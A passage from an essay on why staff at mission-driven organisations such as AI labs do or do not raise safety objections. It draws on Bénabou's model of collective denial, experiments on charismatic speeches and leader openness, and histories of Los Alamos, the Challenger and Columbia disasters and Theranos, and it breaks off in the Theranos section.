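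Suppose a team of five shares the results equally, so α = 0.2. A good project has a quality of 10 and a bad one −10, and the team initially thinks there is an 80% chance that theirs is good. Work costs 1, and s is 0.25. When bad news arrives, anyone who accepts it stops working, while anyone who denies it goes back to believing the original 80% and keeps working.

Suppose that Ana's four colleagues accept the news and stop. If she accepts it too, nothing more happens and her payoff is 0. If she denies it, she spends 1 on work and suffers a loss of 2 from her own contribution to a bad project. She also enjoys some hope. She expects 10 if the project is good, and −2 if it is bad because only she will be working, which averages to 7.6. A quarter of that is 1.9, so her total is:

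−1 − 2 + 1.9 = −1.1

Ana does better to face the facts. Now suppose that her colleagues deny the news and carry on. If she accepts it, their work still costs her 8, and dread adds a quarter of that:

−8 − 2 = −10

If she joins them in denial, the project costs her 10 and her own work costs 1. But her expected payoff is now 6 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10), which gives her 1.5 in hope:

−10 − 1 + 1.5 = −9.5

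This time she is slightly better off in denial, because her colleagues have made the truth so unpleasant. The outcome changes if the bad project is only mediocre, with a quality of 2 instead of −10.

| Quality if the news is bad | Colleagues | Ana accepts | Ana denies | Gain from denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Stop | 0 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| −10 | Carry on | −10 | −9.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Stop | 0 | 1.42 | +1.42 |
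| 2 | Carry on | 2 | 3.1 | +1.1 |

With the mediocre project, Ana gains from denial whether or not her colleagues carry on, but she gains less when they do, because their work makes the bad news less bad. Denial is therefore not contagious. It is also useful here, because a team without it would give up on a project worth doing. An hour of work takes 1 unit of effort from Ana and produces 2 units of value for the team, but only 0.4 of that goes to her. Bénabou calls this valuable kind of denial group morale, as opposed to harmful groupthink.

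(The table simplifies one detail. In the full model, people who rarely deceive themselves trust their hopeful memories more, which changes the first −1.1 to −0.5 and leaves Ana's choice the same.)

The same team can settle into either realism or denial, for some values of s, when:

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

Here q is the original chance of a good project, and θ_H and θ_L are the good and bad qualities. The left side is the pull toward wishful thinking that would exist whatever colleagues did, and the right side is the harm colleagues' denial does to Ana. In the example the two sides are 4 and 8, so the condition holds. When s is between about 0.21 and 0.30, the team may either face the facts or deny them. It always faces them below that range and always denies them above it.

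Mission fervor plausibly increases how much people get from hope. An engineer who believes her project will cure diseases gets more from hope than one who thinks of it as a job, so a more inspiring mission could turn a team that always faces bad news into one that might not. If the lab's staff stopped facing bad news, they would have no concerns to withhold, and a hotline would receive no reports.

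Anyone who reminds such a team of the bad news will be unwelcome. If she does it after her colleagues have done the work, she turns each one's 1.5 of hope into 2.5 of dread and saves nobody anything. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra. Yet before any news arrives, the same people would want to protect her. Denial costs each of them 9.5 if the news turns out bad. It even costs them 1 if the news is good, since a team that always hears good news can't fully trust it. The average loss is:

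0.2 × 9.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.7

This gives a lab a reason to protect dissenters early, before it has anything to hide from itself. (In hierarchies, Bénabou adds, denial tends to spread down from managers, whose decisions affect their staff more than the reverse.)

Bénabou expects collective denial where a new, complex technology usually brings benefits but has a small chance of causing disaster, and where people have few ways to escape. AI labs fit the first condition very well. They also fit the second, because although researchers can easily find other jobs, changing employers would not protect them from a catastrophe caused by AI. Bénabou includes global warming as a danger of this kind.

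The evidence for Bénabou's model is limited. He acknowledged that nobody had formally studied this kind of motivated thinking across a whole firm, and relied on case studies and research into the American housing bubble. That research found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than comparable outsiders to buy a house at the peak, and slower to sell as prices fell. They were apparently fooling themselves as well as their customers, but the research doesn't show that they got their optimism from one another.

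### Whether colleagues see the objector as loyal

Packer's strong identifier thinks of her objection as a service to the group, but her colleagues may not. *Redefining Loyalty* (2026) compared 89 Republicans who opposed Donald Trump in a presidential election with 340 who supported him. Trump's supporters saw the dissenters as less loyal, less typical of the party and more likely to defect than the dissenters saw themselves. People also felt warmer towards dissenters they considered loyal. An election campaign is an extreme case, because the dissenters were helping the other side to win, but safety staff who speak to a journalist or a regulator could meet a similar reaction.

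People's willingness to object also depends on whom the objection seems to favour. *Social Identity and Dissent* reports experiments with left- and right-leaning Israelis. Those who identified strongly with their side were more willing to break its norms when this also meant opposing the other side, and they were especially harsh on fellow members who moved towards the other side. At Anthropic, then, employees may find it easier to say "we are becoming like OpenAI" than "our critics are right", even if both objections are about the same shortened test.

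### From students and zookeepers to AI labs

The experiments on dissent are good evidence about motives, because the researchers controlled what people thought about, but poor evidence about whether people would speak up at personal risk. A volunteer who says she would challenge a norm risks almost nothing, while a lab employee may risk her job, her shares and her friendships. The cadets and zookeepers had more at stake, but those studies were observational, so a third factor, such as conscientiousness, could explain both their devotion and their behaviour.

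Safety objections at labs are also harder to judge than most complaints at work. A zookeeper can see that an animal is ill, but a researcher who thinks a model might deceive its users next year has to argue from tests that her colleagues read differently. Denying a problem is therefore easier in a lab than in a zoo, because a devoted team can find an innocent explanation for an uncertain result without any obvious dishonesty.

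On the other hand, many people at these labs took the job because they were afraid of AI, and they are unlikely to forget that it is dangerous. Bénabou's argument applies more directly to the narrower belief that their own lab is reducing the danger. Someone who has worked on that assumption for five years has strong reason to hope it is true. She may readily report a bug in a model but hesitate to ask whether the company should be training the model at all.

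Devotion to the mission is most likely to lead an employee to speak up when the danger is specific, the employee sees it as a failure of the mission, and there is still time to act. A good test would measure employees' attachment to the mission and to the company separately before a disputed release, then record who objected and when. A lab could run this test with two short questionnaires and its own message archives.

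## Do people object less to a charismatic leader?

Employees can be devoted to a person as well as to a mission or a company. If a lab's staff believe their founder has more foresight than they do, they may be slower to object when he shortens a test. The closest studies measured how hard people work after a charismatic speech, how they behave and think around someone they revere, and which managers they speak up to, but none measured safety objections.

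### What a better speech can do

In November 2013 Birmingham Children's Hospital needed about 30,000 fundraising letters put into envelopes. *Just Words?* (Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues, 2021) describes a field experiment built around the job. Temporary workers came to an agency's office in groups of about eight, learned the task and took up to 350 letters home. Before they left, a professional actor spoke to them for five minutes about why the campaign mattered. The workers did not know they were in a study.

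Some groups heard an ordinary speech. Others heard the same actor make the same points at the same length, but with many more metaphors, stories, contrasts and rhetorical questions, and with livelier gestures. A third set of groups heard the ordinary speech and could earn a bonus of 12p for each envelope beyond the first 220. Everyone received a fixed wage of £28.40.

| Condition | Workers who attended | Envelopes per worker | Cost per envelope |
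|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 35 | 230.9 | 12.3p |
| Charismatic speech | 41 | 271.2 | 10.5p |
| Ordinary speech and bonus | 30 | 277.7 | 13.4p |

The charismatic speech raised output by about 17%, nearly as much as the bonus, and the researchers found no sign of sloppier work. The estimate is rough because there were so few workers. Its p-value of 0.04 implies that the true gain could plausibly be from about 1% to 34%.

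The workers had little reason to object to helping sick children at Christmas, so the experiment could not show whether charisma suppresses objections. The closest thing to an objection was refusing the job, which five of the 106 workers did. None of the five had been in the charismatic groups, which would happen about 8% of the time if refusals were random. Most of the five gave practical reasons, such as problems with returning the boxes, and some may have left before the actor spoke.

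The researchers then ran three experiments with students in Lausanne to learn when charisma works. The students played a game in groups of four, for ten rounds. In each round a player received 20 points and could put any number of them into a common pool, which paid 0.4 points to every player for each point in it:

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × everyone's contributions

Giving a point therefore left the giver 0.6 points worse off but earned the group 1.6. Before the first round, the students watched a film of an actor urging them to contribute.

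| How students watched | Ordinary speech | Charismatic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Alone, with contributions also raising money for a hospital | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Together, with the same hospital donations | 13.6 | 16.1 |

Only the difference in the last row, about 19%, was statistically significant. Watching together made no difference when the speech was dull. The students watched in silence, so they can't have persuaded one another to be more generous.

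In the researchers' model, a player enjoys contributing more if the speaker is charismatic and if the others contribute. When everyone is alike, each player gives:

a = cγ / (1 − α − 3cδ)

Here c is the speaker's charisma, γ is the satisfaction from giving regardless of what others do, δ is how much the other three players' gifts add to it, and α is the 0.4 from the pool. Suppose c is 1 and everyone gives 10 points. If players ignore one another (γ = 6, δ = 0), raising charisma by 10% raises each contribution by 10%, to 11. If they respond to one another (γ = 3, δ = 0.1), the same change raises each contribution by 22%, to 12.2. Listeners' responses to one another can therefore amplify a speaker's small direct effect on each of them. A leader's effect on employees' silence could be amplified in the same way if employees take their cue from colleagues.

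The gap between the speeches was small in the first round and tended to grow, because contributions fell more slowly after the charismatic one. Antonakis and colleagues suspect that a shared experience of charisma helps a group keep going when its members become discouraged. This would help an exhausted team that is close to a cure. At an AI lab, though, people may be discouraged because the test results are bad, and the founder's fortnightly talk to a full room could keep them going when they should have stopped. In an earlier study with other colleagues, Giovanna d'Adda, one of the researchers, found that followers often cheated more when leaders could communicate with them.

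### Awe

The actor in Birmingham was a stranger, so the workers had no particular reason to believe in his gifts, and Weber's kind of charisma depends on that belief. A small brain-imaging study by Schjoedt and colleagues, *The power of charisma* (2011), comes closer to testing that kind of charisma. They scanned Christian and secular volunteers while they listened to prayers, and varied what the volunteers believed about the speakers. When the Christians thought a speaker had healing powers, activity fell in frontal parts of the brain that help people control their attention and weigh information.

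*The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, a later review, interprets this as a suspension of critical evaluation. That may be right, but the scan alone can't establish it, because the same brain regions take part in many tasks and may also become less active when someone relaxes. A better study would have put mistakes into what the speakers said and counted how many the listeners caught. A prayer is also a poor stand-in for a founder's explanation of why a test can wait, since few believers listen to a prayer to check it.

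*The awestruck effect* (Menges, Kilduff and colleagues, 2015) found in three studies, some experimental and some in the field, that followers of charismatic leaders hold back from showing their emotions. In one experiment, people who imagined having a highly charismatic boss suppressed their reactions to both good and bad events (TED, *The dark side of charisma*). Leaders who pay attention to each follower's needs had the opposite effect (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2015).

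An engineer who hides their feelings can still report a bad test result. But many doubts at work begin as unease that nobody has yet put into words, and a founder who sees only calm faces has no reason to ask about it. Menges also argues that suppressing emotion takes mental effort, which leaves less for judging what the leader is saying. He told the University of Cambridge that leaders' charisma "may be intimidating to those who look up to them", and advised leaders to inspire from the podium and ask for advice after stepping off it.

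### Inspiring bosses and open ones

Surveys of real workplaces give more direct evidence about whether employees speak up. *Leadership behavior and employee voice* (Detert and Burris, 2007) compares two kinds of manager behavior in a chain of casual restaurants. One is openness, which means that a manager visibly welcomes ideas and acts on them. The other is transformational leadership, in which a manager offers an inspiring vision, sets high expectations, encourages fresh thinking and pays attention to each person. Charisma is usually counted as part of transformational leadership.

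In a survey of 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts, people who rated their manager highly on either quality also reported speaking up more. The researchers then followed 223 shift managers for ten months. When they controlled for how much each manager had spoken up at the start, only openness predicted speaking up. Openness seems to have worked by making people feel safe, because it had no separate effect once the researchers controlled for that feeling.

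The effects were modest. According to Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, a summary of the study, leadership explained an extra 6% of the variation in voice in the first survey and 2% in the second. Detert and Burris thought openness might matter more in jobs that are harder to leave, since an unhappy cook can go to "the store down the street". AI researchers can usually find another employer too, so a lab may resemble a restaurant chain in this respect.

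In one of the study's graphs, shift managers with poor performance ratings were predicted to speak up less the more inspiring their boss was. Detert and Burris did not discuss this, and it may be a fluke. They did write that employees can find some inspiring behaviour "both empowering and confining". A manager's vivid picture of the future gives people something to work for, but it may also leave them less room to question that goal.

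The researchers adapted their measure of psychological safety from Amy Edmondson, a Harvard professor who did much to establish the subject. Her interest in it grew out of a study of hospital units published in 1996. She had expected better teams to make fewer medication errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. She concluded that they were more willing to report and discuss mistakes. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that members of teams with more psychological safety were more willing to ask for help, discuss errors and seek feedback.

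Edmondson's work also suggests that leaders can be both inspiring and open to objections. In 2003 she published a study of 16 surgical teams learning a new heart operation. The most effective surgeons gave their teams a motivating reason for the change and played down their own status so that nurses and technicians would speak up. A surgeon who only motivated the team would have had enthusiastic staff who didn't warn him when he was about to make a mistake.

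Most employees of a large lab rarely speak to its founder, but he may still affect what they say to their own managers. Detert and Treviño (2010), in *Speaking up to higher-ups*, interviewed employees about why they kept quiet. When employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile, they named leaders two to five levels above them almost as often as they named their immediate bosses. A patient, open team leader therefore has a limited ability to encourage dissent if her engineers believe the founder has already decided.

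Even these studies mostly concern suggestions for improvement. The closest to safety is a survey of 239 food handlers at 66 restaurants in Taiwan on how leadership affects whether people speak up about food safety. Penn State reports that the effect depended partly on employees' motives, including the wish not to be disliked. Raising a safety concern is easier in a kitchen than in an AI lab, because kitchen workers agree more about what is dangerous.

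### What power does to the person listening

An objection also needs a leader who will use it. Psychologists often study this by asking someone for an estimate, showing them another person's estimate and letting them revise their own. The weight they put on the advice is:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a founder puts the chance of a new model causing serious harm at 2%, and his head of testing puts it at 10%. If he moves to 4%, he has gone a quarter of the way to her estimate, which gives her advice a weight of 0.25. With a weight of 0.1, he would have moved only to 2.8%. If the lab delays any model whose risk he puts above 3%, her warning would delay the release only at the higher weight.

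Kelly See, Elizabeth Morrison and colleagues tested how power affects the weight people give to advice in *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (2011). They first surveyed working professionals and found that coworkers rated the more powerful ones as less likely to take advice. They then ran experiments in which they made some participants feel more powerful. These participants took less advice than the others, largely because they were more confident in their own judgement. In the last experiment, their final answers were also less accurate.

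These experiments concern power, which leaders can have without charisma. But if confidence makes leaders ignore advice, an admired founder is more likely to ignore it than an ordinary executive. Both get power from their jobs, but the founder also gains confidence from employees who think he is brilliant.

Managers with too little confidence can also discourage employees from speaking up. In 2014 Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel found that managers who doubted their own competence asked for less input. In an experiment, people made to feel like incompetent managers thought worse of an employee who spoke up. So at a lab, a nervous middle manager may feel threatened by a warning, and an overconfident founder may then see no need for it.

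### Whether the research measures charisma at all

*A Critical Assessment of Charismatic—Transformational Leadership Research* (van Knippenberg and Sitkin, 2013) argues that much of the research defines charismatic leaders by their effects. Some items on the standard questionnaires ask followers whether the leader inspires pride, trust and unusual effort, so researchers learn very little from finding that followers who say yes are also satisfied and committed.

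Such questionnaires also make it hard to separate charisma from other good qualities. Van Knippenberg and Sitkin cite a correlation of 0.73 between scores on the most popular questionnaire and ratings of how far leaders let others take part in decisions. Employees who like their boss may give high marks for everything, so a survey meant to test whether charisma reduces dissent may be comparing popular bosses with unpopular ones. The restaurant study has this problem too, although measuring voice twice helped.

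A deeper objection, made in 1985 by the organisational psychologist James Meindl and his colleagues, is that people romanticise leadership and give leaders the credit or blame for results that had many causes. When a company does very well, observers look for a remarkable person at the top and usually conclude that the leader is one. A textbook from eCampusOntario describes a study in which chief executives seemed more charismatic after their companies had performed well, but their charisma did not predict how well the companies did next.

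If a company's success both makes its founder seem charismatic and makes employees less likely to object, charisma may have no effect of its own. Employees might object less because the company's recent gambles succeeded, and they would do the same under a dull chief executive with that record. This matters for the AI labs, where a few years of major technical progress have made several founders look visionary.

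Experiments with speeches avoid part of this problem. In Birmingham the researchers chose which workers heard which speech, so earlier success could not explain the difference, and they counted envelopes instead of asking workers how inspired they felt. In *Charisma*, Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues (2016) also propose a definition that doesn't depend on results. They define charisma as a way of signalling that draws on values, symbols and emotion, so under their definition someone can be charismatic without having any influence.

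The experiments cover only a small part of what Weber meant by charisma. A five-minute speech can't reproduce ten years of admiration. The researchers also changed many features of the speech at once, so they can't tell which ones mattered. When they added similar rhetoric to written messages in another experiment, contributions did not rise. The healing study deals with belief in a person's gifts, but it measured blood flow in the brain, not whether people objected. An experiment would be more informative than any of these if it gave people a decision with a hidden flaw, under a leader they already revere, and counted who pointed out the flaw.

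Antonakis and colleagues also say in the same review that a leader who is always consulting and developing people may come to seem less extraordinary. Asking for objections could therefore reduce some of the awe a founder relies on. They add that charismatic leaders can be loathed as well as loved, because people who reject their values react strongly against them. Charisma might therefore provoke more dissent in a group with mixed values, but a lab that hires for belief in its mission will have few people who reject the leader's values.

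### Agreement, deference and fear of isolation

If staff do object less to a charismatic founder, there are at least three possible reasons. He may have persuaded them that a release is safe (agreement). They may think it looks unsafe but assume he knows better (deference). Or they may think he is wrong but keep quiet because they expect their colleagues to turn against them (fear of isolation).

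Agreement best explains the results of the Lausanne experiments, since students gave their own money after a speech and had no boss to please. But the speech had more effect when students watched it together, which suggests that the presence of others strengthened the message. Deference is most likely when nobody can be sure who is right. Antonakis and colleagues argue that followers give charismatic leaders the benefit of the doubt in such conditions, and judging the risks of a new AI model involves about as much uncertainty as any business decision.

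The classic evidence on fear of isolation comes from Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, which did not involve leaders. Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Many went along with the group, but only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. Some people feel this pressure more than others. The Conversation's *Leadership transparency alone doesn't guarantee employees will speak up in the workplace* reports that open communication by leaders generally encourages employees to speak up, but that those whose self-worth depends on approval don't feel safe with a candid leader.

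All three reasons produce the same silence in a meeting. Almost all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter backing Altman in November 2023, but we can't tell from the signatures alone which of them had been persuaded. To tell the reasons apart, a researcher would have to change the circumstances and see who begins to object.

| Reason for silence | Leader's name taken off the plan | Anonymous channel | News that colleagues are worried too |
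|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Still silent | Still silent | Might object |
| Deference | Objects | Still silent | Might object |
| Fear of isolation | Might object | Objects | Objects |

It would also help to ask people for a private estimate of the danger before the leader gives his opinion, and again afterwards. Those he has persuaded will lower their estimates and be able to explain why. Those who are deferring to him may lower theirs too, but their only reason will be that he seems confident, and they will change their estimates again if he changes his mind. People who are afraid of their colleagues will give the same estimate both times, provided they trust that it will stay private.

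The right remedy depends on why people don't object. Suppose a test result worries 40 engineers, but only 10 object after the founder speaks. Of the other 30, 10 have been persuaded, 12 are deferring to him, and 8 are afraid of their colleagues. An anonymous hotline would bring in at most 8 more objections. Collecting anonymous written views before he speaks could bring in all 30, including the 10 from people he would have persuaded. Some of those 10 would waste everyone's time, because a founder who talks people out of a worry is sometimes right.

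## How did earlier mission-driven organisations treat dissent?

Experiments can't reproduce a war, a launch deadline or years of admiration for one person, so evidence on how these affect dissent has to come from history. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, had an urgent mission and a director whom many of its scientists revered. NASA had a mission but, by the 1980s, no leader of that kind. Theranos, a blood-testing company, had an admired founder, a promise to save lives and strict secrecy. People objected at all three, and enough records survive to trace what happened to their objections.

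### An open laboratory

The US Army opened Los Alamos in New Mexico in 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project, under the command of General Leslie Groves. The laboratory's scientific director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, first guessed that as few as six scientists might be enough, but by June 1945 about 8,750 people lived there. *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) describes how residents could not agree whether Los Alamos was an army post, a factory or a university department, and so often did not know who had authority.

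Groves wanted each scientist to know only what his own task required, calling this "the very heart of security". Many of the physicists thought this would slow the work, and Oppenheimer took their side. He defended a weekly colloquium where staff with science degrees could hear what other groups were doing and suggest improvements. He also told a security officer that "anybody can sit on anybody else's desk" in his laboratory, after the officer complained that a young soldier had sat on the edge of his desk.

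Thorpe and Shapin argue that Oppenheimer's charisma upheld this open order. When people don't know which rules apply, they look for someone who can vouch for the right way to behave, and the scientists looked to him. On this account, his charisma made criticism easier, at least of technical work.

Before he championed openness, Oppenheimer agreed to run the laboratory under military discipline and took an army physical. The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher refused to join on those terms, partly because they thought scientists with military ranks would be unable to criticise their superiors. When Bacher eventually accepted a post, his letter included his resignation, effective on the day the army took over the laboratory. Groves gave way because the project needed the people who were threatening to stay away. Their objection also helped to make Oppenheimer the leader they later admired,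 so his charisma was partly a result of dissent.

Colleagues' testimony about Oppenheimer is more favourable than the record. They credited him with the colloquium, but Hans Bethe had proposed it. The physicist Emilio Segrè found Oppenheimer's ostentation "slightly ridiculous". Thorpe and Shapin also acknowledge that every use of the word "charisma" they know of to describe him dates from after the bomb worked. His success may have led some of his staff to remember him as magnetic.

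David Hawkins, a philosopher on the staff, recalled that when an argument began at a board meeting, Oppenheimer would listen patiently and then summarise it so that no disagreement remained. This skill is useful when metallurgists are arguing about a container for molten plutonium, but dangerous if the summary smooths over a correct objection.

Even a technical warning could have no effect. In late 1944 physicists at Los Alamos began stacking small cubes of enriched uranium by hand to find out how much would sustain a chain reaction, and decided not to use elaborate safety devices. Robert Wilson, who headed another division, objected forcibly but then let the matter drop because it was "none of my business". A few months later he was standing beside one of these physicists as the stack grew, and asked why the neutron counter was silent. They found that its power was off, and when they switched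 it on, it showed that a few more cubes could have killed them.

Wilson complained to the man's group leader, then to the division leader, and finally, in a rage, to Oppenheimer. The next day he went back to the desert to prepare for the bomb test. Wilson writes in *A Reluctant Division Leader* that he should have stayed to pursue the complaint, because he might have saved two lives. He probably meant Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, who died after accidents in similar experiments in 1945 and 1946. Wilson easily got a hearing at every level, but nobody made sure anything changed.

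### Objections to the bomb itself

Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Towards the end of 1944 it became clear that Germany had given up trying. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, concluded that he no longer had a reason to stay and asked to leave. Security officers produced a thick file that accused him of spying. He showed that the accusation was false, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, and according to The New York Review of Books they threatened him with arrest if he did. They agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

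So his colleagues saw a man leave for family reasons, not one who objected to the work.

*Rotblat Account* lists the reasons other scientists gave for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let somebody else decide. Loyalty to Oppenheimer is not on the list. Rotblat was writing about other people's motives some forty years later, so the list is limited evidence, but it suggests that interesting work can keep people on a project without a leader's influence.

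Wilson spoke up instead. In early 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. As he recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, Oppenheimer warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers. Wilson held it anyway and invited Oppenheimer. About twenty people came to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

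Oppenheimer came and, in Wilson's words, "dominated the meeting". He pointed out that governments would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations. If they did so without knowing that such a weapon was possible, the army might keep it secret afterwards, and the peace would be based on ignorance of it. The group agreed that they should build the bomb and demonstrate it. The argument was serious, and they may have accepted it on its merits. But they had gathered to ask whether to stop, and the man in charge gave them a new reason to continue. Wilson also said he always felt about a foot taller in Oppenheimer's presence, which probably made Oppenheimer harder to argue with.

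The best-organised objections within the Manhattan Project came from its Chicago laboratory. In June 1945 a committee there under the physicist James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race, and urged demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place instead. Within days, a panel of four scientists chaired by Oppenheimer replied that it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", though it also reported that scientists disagreed.

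Leo Szilard, who had persuaded Einstein to alert President Roosevelt to atomic energy in 1939, then bypassed the panel. His *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the exact terms of surrender and refused them. The petition was partly a moral protest, but it was also safety dissent because it warned of "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". Szilard and 69 others signed in Chicago. Howard Gest, a chemist who signed at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, later counted 67 names from there.

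No such list came from Los Alamos. Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* states that Oppenheimer quashed the petition, but Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, found no sign of a ban. Szilard had sent a copy to the physicist Edward Teller, and Oppenheimer talked Teller out of circulating it. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Teller said much later that he was ashamed of having given in. Oppenheimer had told him that scientists had no business meddling in politics.

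Teller wrote something different at the time. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, from July 1945, he told Szilard that he was not convinced. He thought that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to show people that the next war would be fatal, and that the accident of having invented it gave scientists no special right to decide its use. Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who saw evidence that Teller and Oppenheimer never disagreed about this.

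It is therefore hard to say whether Teller deferred to Oppenheimer or agreed with him. The letter is better evidence than Teller's memory, particularly since he had testified against Oppenheimer at a security hearing in 1954 and had reason to shift the blame. But the letter's argument is close to the one he says Oppenheimer gave him, so he may have adopted it as his own within days, as someone strongly influenced by a charismatic leader might.

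Chicago and Los Alamos served the same mission, but they differed in more than their leadership, so comparing them does not isolate Oppenheimer's effect. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, notes that Chicago had solved most of its problems by 1944, so its scientists had time to talk about the future, while Los Alamos was racing to finish. She adds that near the end of his life, Richard Feynman said that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined.

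The petition failed even where people signed it. Szilard's colleagues insisted that it go through official channels, and Groves sent it by a roundabout route. It reached the office of the secretary of war on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, while the secretary was in Europe, and an assistant filed it. Formal channels can help officials control dissenters as well as help dissenters be heard. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, one of the officers who handled the petition, had recommended showing it to the president because this would help to control the scientists and "confine their activities to proper channels".

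The scientists' objections also changed as they were passed up the hierarchy. American Diplomacy's *False Dissenters* (2001) argues that neither the Franck committee nor Szilard's petition opposed every use of the bomb, but that Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, created the impression that they did. Total opposition is easier to dismiss than a request to tell Japan the surrender terms first. In a poll of Chicago scientists, 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 15% wanted the most effective military use. Atomic Archive reports that someone summarised the results as 87% in favour of some sort of military use.

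Oppenheimer might not have changed the outcome even if he had backed the petitioners. In the Harvard Gazette's *Closer look at ‘father of atomic bomb’*, the historian Steven Shapin says Oppenheimer did little or nothing for them but also had no significant political power.

He could affect the debate inside his own laboratory, where the record suggests a distinction between dissent over means (how to reach a goal) and dissent over ends (whether to pursue the goal, or what to use the result for). Los Alamos was remarkably open to dissent over means but mostly closed to dissent over ends. The openness may even have made this harder to notice, because people who argue freely about explosives do not feel silenced.

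### Challenger and Columbia

NASA is a harder case for this distinction, because its engineers objected only to means and still lost. Wernher von Braun, a charismatic figure, ran the agency's rocket centre in Alabama during the Apollo programme, but he left that post in 1970. The managers who ran the space shuttle programme in the 1980s got their authority from their positions.

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued by telephone that NASA should not launch Challenger the next morning, because forecasters expected a night well below freezing. The worst leak past an O-ring had occurred on the coldest earlier launch, when the joints were at 53°F (12°C), and the engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson feared that colder rubber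 would seal too slowly. Thiokol recommended waiting for at least 53°F.

One NASA manager said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, and another asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff left the call to talk privately. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then approved the launch without asking the engineers to vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission found that the officials who gave the final go-ahead had never heard about the objection.

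The engineers' case looked weaker than it was. Rings had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain much. But that impression came from looking at the damaged flights alone. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, seven had damage at these joints, and the three coldest were all among the seven. If temperature made no difference, the chance of that would be:

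(7/23) × (6/22) × (5/21) ≈ 0.02

Someone who has already thought of this comparison can make it in a few minutes. The engineers had an afternoon to prepare for an audience that wanted proof.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan drew on years of archival research to argue that the launch resulted from the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to treat as normal what it would once have taken as a warning. Many people had instead concluded that managers knowingly gambled with lives to keep to the schedule. The designers had expected no damage to the shuttle's O-rings. When a ring came back eroded in 1981, engineers studied it, calculated that it still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. They then saw each later case of damage as more of the same. Some of the engineers who objected to the launch in 1986 had taken part in those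 earlier judgements.

Vaughan's account does not depend on a revered leader, or even on much fear. It also differs from Bénabou's model of wishful thinking, because the engineers examined the bad news closely and recorded it. Their mistake was to compare each flight with the previous one instead of with the original design.

Two Thiokol engineers who opposed launching Challenger suffered professionally for it. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the approval. After he and Roger Boisjoly testified about the night before the launch, Thiokol moved them away from their work. After members of Congress threatened its contracts, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the booster joint. Boisjoly, shunned by colleagues, left the company.

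On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, again killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during the launch. Foam had broken off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and managers had come to regard the loss as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers thought they were unnecessary. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email about the possible danger, citing the posters around NASA that told staff to say so if something was not safe. He never sent it because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

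The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that NASA had not corrected the organisational causes of the Challenger accident, although it had redesigned the boosters and set up a new safety office after 1986. In both cases, the board said, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe. Replacing a revered founder with ordinary managers and formal procedures would not by itself prevent an organisation from putting the same burden of proof on dissenters.

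### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. She spoke of a world in which nobody would have to say goodbye too soon to someone they loved. In *Bad Blood* (2018), the journalist John Carreyrou reports that she told her staff she was building a religion, and that anyone who did not believe in it should leave. She also discouraged engineers from talking to chemists, so that only she had the full picture. Nobody at Theranos stopped her, as the physicist Isidor Rabi had stopped General Leslie Groves from imposing something similar at Los Alamos.

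Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung joined Theranos as recent graduates in 2013. Shultz noticed that the company overstated the accuracy of its tests. Its syphilis test detected 65% of infected samples in one trial and 80% in a second, but the company reported 95%. At 65%, the test would miss about one in three infected patients. Cheung saw machines fail their quality checks and objected to using them on patients' blood.

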